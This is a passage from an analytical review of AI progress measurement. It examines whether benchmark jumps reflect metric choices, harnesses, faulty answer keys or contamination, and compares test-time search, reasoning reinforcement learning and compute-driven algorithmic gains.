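These are common ways to score a language test, so many of the jumps would appear under them anyway, which makes the 92% figure less striking than it looks. The Brier score can also mislead. On a four-option question, a model that assigns all its probability to a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The lower score is better, but neither model has any ability to identify the right answer.

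Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar point about the Brier score and report a threshold that remains when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same kind of text and compared them on 12 tests. On eight, scores improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and the word problems of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then rose. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On MMLU, the probability the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until that point, so right-or-wrong grading doesn't explain the threshold. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models on a memory task. Larger models learned the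 task after fewer examples, but nearly all the models learned it at about the same loss.

Chance differences between training runs can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers at each size, differing only in random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't, and the split remained when performance was measured by a continuous loss. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, while the most common result jumped. Researchers usually have only one run at each large scale, so their results can jump even when the chance of success rises smoothly.

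Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU. They reset the last layers of a Qwen model to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored 25% or more. Copies of a model three times larger all scored around chance or better. Resetting the last layers only imitates separate training runs, but the results suggest that part of the MMLU threshold comes from learning the test's format.

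The metric therefore explains the arithmetic jumps well and the MMLU threshold less well. Even for arithmetic, finding a smooth curve afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump, since anyone can smooth a rising curve by choosing another scale. In the table above, though, a forecaster who knew the second model's error rate per step, and how fast that rate was halving, could have predicted the next two scores.

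### Input length on ARC-AGI-1

Shortly after OpenAI announced o3, the blogger anokas argued in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that grid size exaggerated the model's gain on the benchmark. Earlier models solved many small puzzles but struggled when the example grids had more than about 512 cells in total. o3 raised that limit to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle grids of that size can suddenly solve a large part of the test. People's success rates don't depend on grid size.

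To test the idea, anokas duplicated every row and column of some puzzles, which quadrupled the number of cells without making the rule much harder. Of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on its first try, it solved only 8 in the enlarged form. Some of the failures were probably bad luck, because o1-mini had also failed to repeat 18 of the 57 successes recorded by ARC Prize, but luck can't plausibly explain 31 failures out of 39.

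The experiment shows that long inputs held back an earlier model, but anokas had no access to o3 and couldn't measure how much it gained from handling them better. Keeping track of a large grid is also arguably part of solving the puzzle. o3 did improve, but the score may overstate how much better it had become at finding rules.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mostly from the harness around the model.

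In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
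| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to keep working out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view.

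The artifact appears when someone compares models across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different, standard harness. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large jump, and the remaining 37 points reflect the change of harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the standard harness allows models to be compared under the same conditions and the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

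### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

Errors in an answer key can create a plateau in scores, then a jump when they are corrected. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a repaired set, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

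Epoch left 203 problems unchanged, or 58% of the old set. Before the repair, all the models it had tested had together solved 57%. The match may be a coincidence, because some errors may not have affected the answer, but the apparent limit on the models was probably due largely to errors in the answer key. A chart that joins scores from the old and new sets will show a jump in June 2026 that comes from the repair rather than from better models. Epoch therefore retested some older models on the repaired problems.

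Answers can also leak into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of software-engineering tasks that uses automated tests to check a model's code. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the set was increasingly contaminated and stopped using it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

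About 82 of the benchmark's problems, a sixth of the set, have faulty tests. A model that always wrote correct code without having seen the answers might therefore score only about 84%. A model that had seen the original solutions could score higher by reproducing the details that the faulty tests happen to require, so gains near the top of this benchmark may partly come from memorization.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test for similar flaws.

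### Checks for a genuine jump

New questions rule out leaked answers if they were written after the model's training ended. MathArena takes them from new competitions. But they may be easier or harder than the old questions, and there may be very few. The 2025 olympiad had only six problems, and their mix of difficulty happened to suit existing systems. New questions also don't remove the effect of all-or-nothing scoring, and they can contain errors. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, which probably meant that few outsiders could check the answers.

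Giving both systems the same number of attempts, the same token budget and the same tools shows whether one still scores higher. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries and 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch's own run gave 11%. Epoch didn't know which settings had produced the higher scores. A similar difference in conditions may explain part of the gap between o3-preview and the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1.

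However, no way of making budgets equal is neutral. Astra's two runs cost similar amounts and gave very different scores, so evaluators still have to choose a harness. A system that uses long reasoning well may also score no better than its predecessor at a small budget. Testing both systems at several budgets is more informative than any single comparison.

**Continuous scores** can show whether all-or-nothing marking exaggerated a jump. If mistakes are independent, −ln(score) is roughly proportional to the number of mistakes per step, whatever the number of steps. Here is the calculation for the AIME results that marked the arrival of reasoning models:

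| Model | AIME 2024 | −ln(score) | Mistakes per step relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 2.38 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 36.7% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 0.30 | 0.12 |

o1's lead remains large on this scale. If each further tenfold increase in pretraining compute reduced mistakes as much as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did, matching o1 would take about 26 times GPT-4.5's compute. The same estimate in percentage points was 24 times, so the scoring rule hardly affects the comparison.

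This calculation assumes that o1 only makes fewer mistakes, but it probably also corrects more of them. Measuring this directly would require the models' outputs or probabilities, which companies often keep private. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3's answers but had to rely on published results for other models.

When a model improves on several tests, a flaw in one of them is less likely to explain the jump. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, expected o3 to win an olympiad gold medal easily because it had scored 25% on FrontierMath. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, o3-mini had a similar announced score and came nowhere near that standard. This mismatch is a reason not to generalise from one test, but it doesn't show that the gain was false, because FrontierMath tests finding answers and the olympiad tests writing proofs.

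A measurement artifact can also affect several tests at once. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) discusses two measures of AI progress that both sped up in 2024: Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines about 50 benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Lewis suggests that both began to rely more on multi-step tasks at about that time, and small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains on such tasks. In the index, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive. Reasoning models also arrived at about the same time, so a real acceleration could look much the same.

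### When the threshold matters anyway

A jump in the number of problems solved can matter even if the underlying ability improved smoothly. Someone who needs a complete answer has little use for 27 correct steps out of 30. If answers are easy to check, raising the solve rate from 4% to 40% cuts the average number of attempts per solved problem from 25 to 2.5, which can make an impractical tool useful.

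If nobody can check the answers, the same jump matters much less, because most answers are still wrong. To solve 99% of 30-step problems, a model would have to get each step right about 99.97% of the time. Lewis contrasts autopilots, which are useless until they almost never fail, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero might be transformative.

Schaeffer and colleagues mention the fear that larger models will acquire dangerous abilities without warning. Their result is somewhat reassuring, because a continuous measure could give a warning before an ability becomes usable, but only if evaluators use one. A computer attack that takes 30 steps works only if every step does, so an evaluator who records only completed attacks would see almost nothing until the model was close to carrying them out regularly.

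## Whether test-time search and reasoning reinforcement learning are new methods or new ways to spend compute

Two techniques behind the recent jumps in benchmark scores are hard to classify as either new methods or new ways to spend compute. One is test-time search, which generates many candidate solutions to a question and selects or improves them. The other is reinforcement learning on reasoning. Researchers hold three positions on how to classify them.

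Chollet and ARC Prize treat test-time search and reasoning reinforcement learning as new ideas. In June 2025, ARC Prize wrote that o3-preview's score had marked the end of scaling through pretraining alone. It had been less impressed by o1, which it described as a shift from memorising answers to memorising reasoning.

OpenAI presented test-time search and reasoning reinforcement learning as additional, separate ways to spend compute to raise scores. According to its o1 announcement, the model's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), Noam Brown of OpenAI gives an economic reason for spending more compute on thinking. He points out that training costs had grown rapidly, while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a cent.

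A third position is that new methods make new ways to spend compute usable. Ord comes closest to it in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, where he estimates that reinforcement learning let models make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than before. He thinks this may be its most important legacy for language models.

To help decide between the positions, we can ask whether the older model could have reached the same score with more compute of the same kind, and how much more it would have needed.

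### What extra test-time compute buys

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested several ways of spending more compute per answer on 500 MATH problems. They used a PaLM 2 model and a verifier, a second model trained to judge solutions. In the simplest method, the model wrote many answers independently and the verifier chose among them. In another, the model revised its earlier answers. In beam search, the verifier scored each step and the model continued only the most promising partial solutions.

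More elaborate search was not reliably better. Beam search did best at small compute budgets but often fell behind at large ones. A version that looked several steps ahead before each choice generally did worse than the others for the same compute. The search had started to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing. When the model revised its answers, it turned about 38% of the correct ones into wrong ones at the next attempt. Choosing the best answer from the whole sequence of attempts reduced the damage.

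Snell and colleagues then sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Choosing the best strategy for each group matched the simplest version's performance with as little as a quarter of the compute. On the hardest group, no search method made much progress.

"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" compares extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger. Suppose the small model uses X compute for pretraining and normally uses Y to generate answers. A model M times larger uses M(X + Y) in total. With the same total, the small model can use M(X + Y) − X on answers, which is M + (M − 1)X/Y times its normal amount. If R is the number of tokens generated per pretraining token, X/Y is about 3/R, because pretraining takes roughly three times as much compute per token as generation.

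| Tokens generated per pretraining token (R) | Test-time compute available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times normal |
| 0.79 | about 63 times normal |
| 22 | about 16 times normal |

At the two lower values of R, the small model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium problems. The larger model was usually better on hard problems or when the models had to generate many tokens. Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time compute and pretraining compute are not interchangeable one for one. They also had to fine-tune the small model before it could revise its answers usefully, so some of the extra compute helped only after a change in training.

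### Trading training for search in Hex

The exchange is much smoother in Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then varied how many positions some of the agents searched before each move, from 1 to 512.

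On the largest board, ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less search at the same playing strength. Jones had thought test-time compute was much cheaper than training compute, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He explains that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

Even in Hex, more training can replace test-time search only until the search has shrunk to a single position. Each agent's strength also follows an S-curve as its search grows, so more search eventually stops helping.

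Hex is probably a favourable case because AlphaZero learns by imitating its own search. The rules also determine the winner, so training never depends on a verifier that can be wrong. A language model working on a MATH problem has neither advantage. If it almost never produces a correct solution, extra attempts will rarely give the verifier a correct one to select.

### Sampling a model without reasoning training

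A direct test of the older method is to let a model answer many times before reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* with Qwen3-14B-Base and a Gemma model of similar size. They trained copies of both on 48,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then compared the versions before and after training. They measured Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts.

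Reinforcement learning usually raised a model's score when it had one attempt at each problem but lowered the score when it had 1,024, especially in mathematics. The models could therefore already solve many of these problems before reinforcement learning, though not reliably.

BoxNet, a puzzle task, gave the opposite result. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt per puzzle and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. If the untrained model had a 3.8% chance of solving each puzzle, 1,024 attempts would solve practically all of them. It solved only a third, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of the puzzles, which limits the gains from repeated sampling.

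| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 10% |

Most of the unsolved puzzles probably had success rates below 0.1%. More attempts help little at such rates, but training that raises the rate tenfold can make a puzzle solvable.

Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in 16 answers per question from each version of Qwen. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question, but a sample of 16 can easily miss a rare strategy. They argue that reinforcement learning can produce these changes just by making existing strategies more or less likely.

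That would make reinforcement learning more a way to use an existing ability reliably than a source of new ability. But the result may not hold for the much larger runs at leading companies. The training runs lasted only 200 steps, and another group reported that longer training increased the range of problems a model could solve.

### The cost of not knowing which answer is right

Pass@N gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones. A user without an answer key needs a way to choose. OpenAI measured the difference this makes at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. Its system, a version of o1 with further training in programming, wrote many candidate programs for each problem:

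- With 50 programs chosen at random, it would have scored 156 points on average.
- With 50 programs chosen by tests and a learned scoring function, it scored 213.
- With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, it scored 362, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

The same system could therefore fall far short of gold or exceed it, depending on how many of its programs the contest would check.

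Without a checker, the usual way to choose an answer from many attempts is majority voting. On AIME, voting over 64 attempts added only about 4 points to GPT-4o's score, or 0.07 log-odds per doubling of attempts. At this rate, GPT-4o would need about 49 doublings, or roughly 500 trillion attempts per problem, to match a single attempt by o1. In practice it would never match o1, because voting settles on the model's most common answer and stops improving.

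*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) is the main counterexample. It reports that, with carefully tuned test-time search, a 0.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on MATH and AIME problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Search clearly made up for a lot of model size. But a small model from 2025 may have trained on solutions written by reasoning models, so this is weak evidence about what GPT-4o could have done. The method also depends on a trained verifier, not just on extra compute.

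### More chains or longer chains

A system can spend test-time compute on more chains of thought or on longer ones. Ord found that reasoning models often go from 20% to 80% on a test when they use 100 times as much test-time compute, which is a gain of 0.42 log-odds per doubling. This held roughly for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME problems, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1.

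| How the extra compute was spent | Log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, more attempts with voting, AIME | 0.07 |
| o1, more attempts with voting, AIME | 0.09 |
| o3-preview, more samples, ARC-AGI-1 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning models thinking for longer, typical | 0.42 |

Doubling how long a model thinks raises scores about four to six times as much as doubling the number of chains. This is probably because a model can notice and correct a mistake within a chain, whereas separate chains may repeat the same mistake. The comparison is rough because it covers different models and tests, and OpenAI's chart for o1 doesn't separate the ways of using extra compute.

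GPT-4o and o1 gained about the same from voting, so reinforcement learning hardly changed how much extra attempts help. It did make longer reasoning more useful. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is probably the same model before reasoning training. With chains of thought of equal length, the newer model was only slightly better, and most of its lead came from using chains about 30 times longer.

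Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same pair of models and attributed the gain about equally to training and longer thinking. Epoch measured each part as a compute-equivalent gain, while Ord compared benchmark scores, so the estimates aren't directly comparable. Neither estimate shows how much credit each part deserves, since longer thinking was useful only because of the training.

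### Does o3 search?

In ARC Prize's December 2024 post on o3-preview's ARC-AGI-1 results, Chollet speculated that o3 used a more radical kind of test-time search. He suggested that it searched among many possible chains of thought, much as AlphaZero searches among moves, while an evaluator model judged which chains were promising. He noted that a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens and thousands of dollars, which seemed to imply that the system explored a huge number of paths.

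VentureBeat reported at the time that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed, saying that a reasoning model simply writes one long chain of thought. This fits OpenAI's earlier statement that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to correct its mistakes and change its approach when it got stuck.

The answer affects how to classify o3. If Chollet was right, OpenAI had added a new procedure at test time. If the other researchers were right, o3 produced text the same way earlier language models did, and the new method was in its training.

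Later evidence favours the single-chain explanation. In June 2025, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had told it to set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort. The most expensive setting therefore produced 1,024 separate chains, so a guided search isn't needed to explain the very large token count. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also matched o1 on AIME by writing single chains, so reaching that level doesn't require an evaluator.

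Neither finding rules out that o3 searched within a chain. ARC Prize notes that outsiders can't be sure which systems use backtracking or grader models. Sampling 1,024 chains and choosing a common answer is also a simple form of search, but Minerva used it in 2022, before reasoning models.

### Returns on reinforcement-learning compute

The best evidence that reinforcement learning is a way to spend compute comes from runs whose results researchers predicted. Khatri and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. When they continued the run to 100,000 hours, the scores closely followed the prediction. A larger model's scores also followed its curve when they extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 hours.

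The highest score a model could reach depended on more than the amount of reinforcement learning. Allowing longer reasoning chains, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the final score. The larger model beat the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Changes to the training recipe also mattered, so a curve fitted to one recipe doesn't show what the next one can achieve.

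Predictions are also less reliable outside the training subject. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two runs, then trained for another 150 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. Both fits predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores less well. The two fits were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the run that included coding levelled off like the S-curve.

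Ord argues that increasing reinforcement learning improves performance much less than the same increase in thinking. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more thinking raised it from 20% to 80%. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times more thinking.

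These gains were cheap at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. The table shows what a tenfold increase does to the total training compute, with pretraining counted as 1:

| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |

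Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from scaling reinforcement learning before it became too expensive.

His more dramatic estimate is less convincing. He calculates that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to give as large a boost as the step from one GPT generation to the next. This assumes that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute, for which he cites Jones and another study. But in Jones's study, which used a board game, 10 times more training was worth 15 times more test-time compute, so 100 times more would be worth only 225 times. Ord's rule is that reinforcement learning needs twice as many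 factors of ten as test-time compute for the same boost, so the increase would be about 50,000-fold. That is still impractical today, but it is 20 times smaller than his figure.

The estimates also assume that the recipe stays the same. A better recipe could produce the same gain with less compute, and OpenAI may have changed its recipe between o1 and o3.

### Epoch's forecast of a slowdown

In early 2025, Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to keep producing large gains. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* noted that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model. Those companies could afford to increase spending on reinforcement learning by several factors of ten.

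By May 2025, Epoch was asking how long this could last. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* reported that o3 had used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly in the reasoning stage, and had come out only four months later. No company had disclosed enough to say how much room was left, so Epoch compared three open models:

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of pretraining compute |
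|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10^23 | less than 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | less than 10^20 | less than 0.01% |

These estimates are uncertain. Khatri and colleagues, for example, put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Before reinforcement learning, Nvidia and Microsoft also trained the other two models on reasoning written by stronger models, which may have reduced the reinforcement learning those two models needed.

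The largest training runs at the time used more than 10^26 FLOP, over 160 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about seven to eleven months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year. Epoch therefore expected growth in reinforcement learning compute to slow, perhaps within a year, and said that progress in reasoning models might slow too. It added that developers could run out of suitable problems even sooner, but that progress could stay fast if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains.

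The forecast about compute was largely right for at least one company. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same point.

The possible slowdown in progress had not appeared by October 2026. In an April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 also kept rising through September.

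Companies haven't published how much reinforcement learning their latest models used, so outsiders can't tell whether its growth slowed, and these results don't show that Epoch was wrong about how compute would grow. If growth did slow, better recipes, further pretraining and longer chains of thought may have made up for it, a possibility Epoch allowed for. But anyone who used the analysis to predict weaker benchmark gains by mid-2026 would have been wrong.

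### Could the older model have caught up?

Whether extra compute alone would let an older model match a reasoning model depends on the older model and on the kind of compute it receives. Epoch AI estimated, from a curve fitted to earlier GPT models, that matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would have taken about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, compute would take about a year and a half to increase that much. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to o1's training compute, though o1 also used far more compute per answer. Epoch's estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, and it warned that they could be too low because they ignore other improvements in pretraining.

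| Step | Extra compute for the older model | Could it match the newer one? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1, GPQA | Pretraining | Probably | About 9 times the pretraining compute |
| GPT-4o to o1, AIME | More attempts with voting | No | Voting levels off |
| GPT-4o to o3-preview, ARC-AGI-1 | More programs, each checked | Perhaps | About 9 million programs per task |
| Qwen3 before and after reinforcement learning, mathematics | Up to 1,024 attempts, each checked | Often | Up to about 1,000 times the test-time compute |
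| o1 to o3, tests charted by OpenAI | Longer thinking | Probably | About 3 times the tokens |

Chollet's position fits AIME and ARC-AGI-1 best, since GPT-4o could not have caught up on either by making more attempts with any affordable amount of compute. It fits GPQA less well, where GPT-4.5 came close to o1 through pretraining. It also understates how much of the later progress came from using more compute for test-time search and reinforcement learning.

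OpenAI's position fits the step from o1 to o3 well. According to Ord, o3's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved performance about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens. But OpenAI's smooth curves come from models that were already learning to reason, so they don't show that GPT-4o could have gained as much from thinking for longer.

Ord's position accounts for both steps, because reinforcement learning created a new way to use compute that companies then scaled, but it needs an exception for tasks where a computer can check each attempt. On the mathematics problems that Cheng and colleagues tested, models without reinforcement learning could already benefit from a thousand attempts if something could pick out the correct answer. For those problems, reinforcement learning mainly replaced heavy use of compute at test time with a one-time use of compute in training.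 When nobody could check the answers, it gave users a benefit that extra attempts could not.

The method also affects how much a system gains from an existing way of using compute. In NVIDIA's olympiad tests, spending tokens on a differently trained version of the model helped six times as much as spending them on more attempts by the same version.

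## Whether new methods arrive once the compute for them is affordable

Reinforcement learning on reasoning worked only once pretrained models could solve some problems unaided, and building such models took a lot of compute. If other methods depend on compute in the same way, forecasters could predict when a method will arrive by estimating when someone can afford to run it. But if compute is often affordable for years before anyone has the right idea, its price is a poor guide to when a method will arrive.

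### Compute first or ideas first

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for compute. According to Sutton, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. General methods that could use far more compute later overtook those programs. Sutton singles out search and learning as methods that seem to scale without limit. He thinks researchers overlook them because they plan as if compute were fixed, when much more becomes available in little more time than a typical research project takes.

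Sutton argues about which methods win in the long run but gives no rule for when they arrive. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, comes closer to a claim about timing. She argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. An idea that appears before suitable hardware exists looks like a failure, which can delay progress. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware by creating a market for chips that suit their methods.

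The rival view is that progress is limited by a lack of new ideas. Vahdati and colleagues attribute this view to Chollet, who holds that general intelligence requires different architectures, not larger models. On this view, extra compute mostly improves methods that will never be good enough.

Forethought describes how more compute could itself lead to new methods. If a method's advantage grows with scale, larger experiments make it easier to notice, even when the first implementation is poor. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat the older design by perhaps a hundredfold, so researchers would be unlikely to miss it for long. This argument applies only to methods that somebody tries and whose advantage grows with scale.

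### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

They began with ablations, in which researchers replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Their test model was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Most of the parts mattered little:

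- A newer way of stabilising the numbers inside the network saved a factor of 1.87.
- A better procedure for updating the weights saved 1.67.
- A better way of encoding word order saved 1.44.
- Different schedules for the size of the weight updates changed the result by less than 5%.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching to the Transformer, gave a predicted gain of 21.7 over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

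Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so they took estimates from other studies, using factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 76, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues is nearly 300 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of this gap to two changes whose benefits grow with compute, one of which is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew as the target loss fell. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

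The other change is the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Under an earlier rule from 2020, a developer with a thousand times more compute would make the model about 155 times larger but use only 6.5 times more text. The Chinchilla rule, from 2022, would increase each about 32-fold. The two rules perform almost equally well at around 10^20 FLOP, and the gap between them widens above that.

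The table below shows the gains when these curves are extended to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
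| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. This supports the idea that compute drives progress in methods, because developers gained far more from these inventions at larger scales than they could have at the scale of the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware.

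However, the figure of 352 is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the LSTM curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope would change the estimate a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it.

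The comparison may also have favored the Transformer, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Removing dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

The share of progress that depends on scale could also be larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that found factors of 7 and 20, both growing with compute.

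### Other experiments on small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. It counts the Transformer as compute-dependent. The Transformer compares all the tokens in a text at once, which suits processors that do many calculations in parallel, but the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. An LSTM avoids this growth but has to process the tokens in order.

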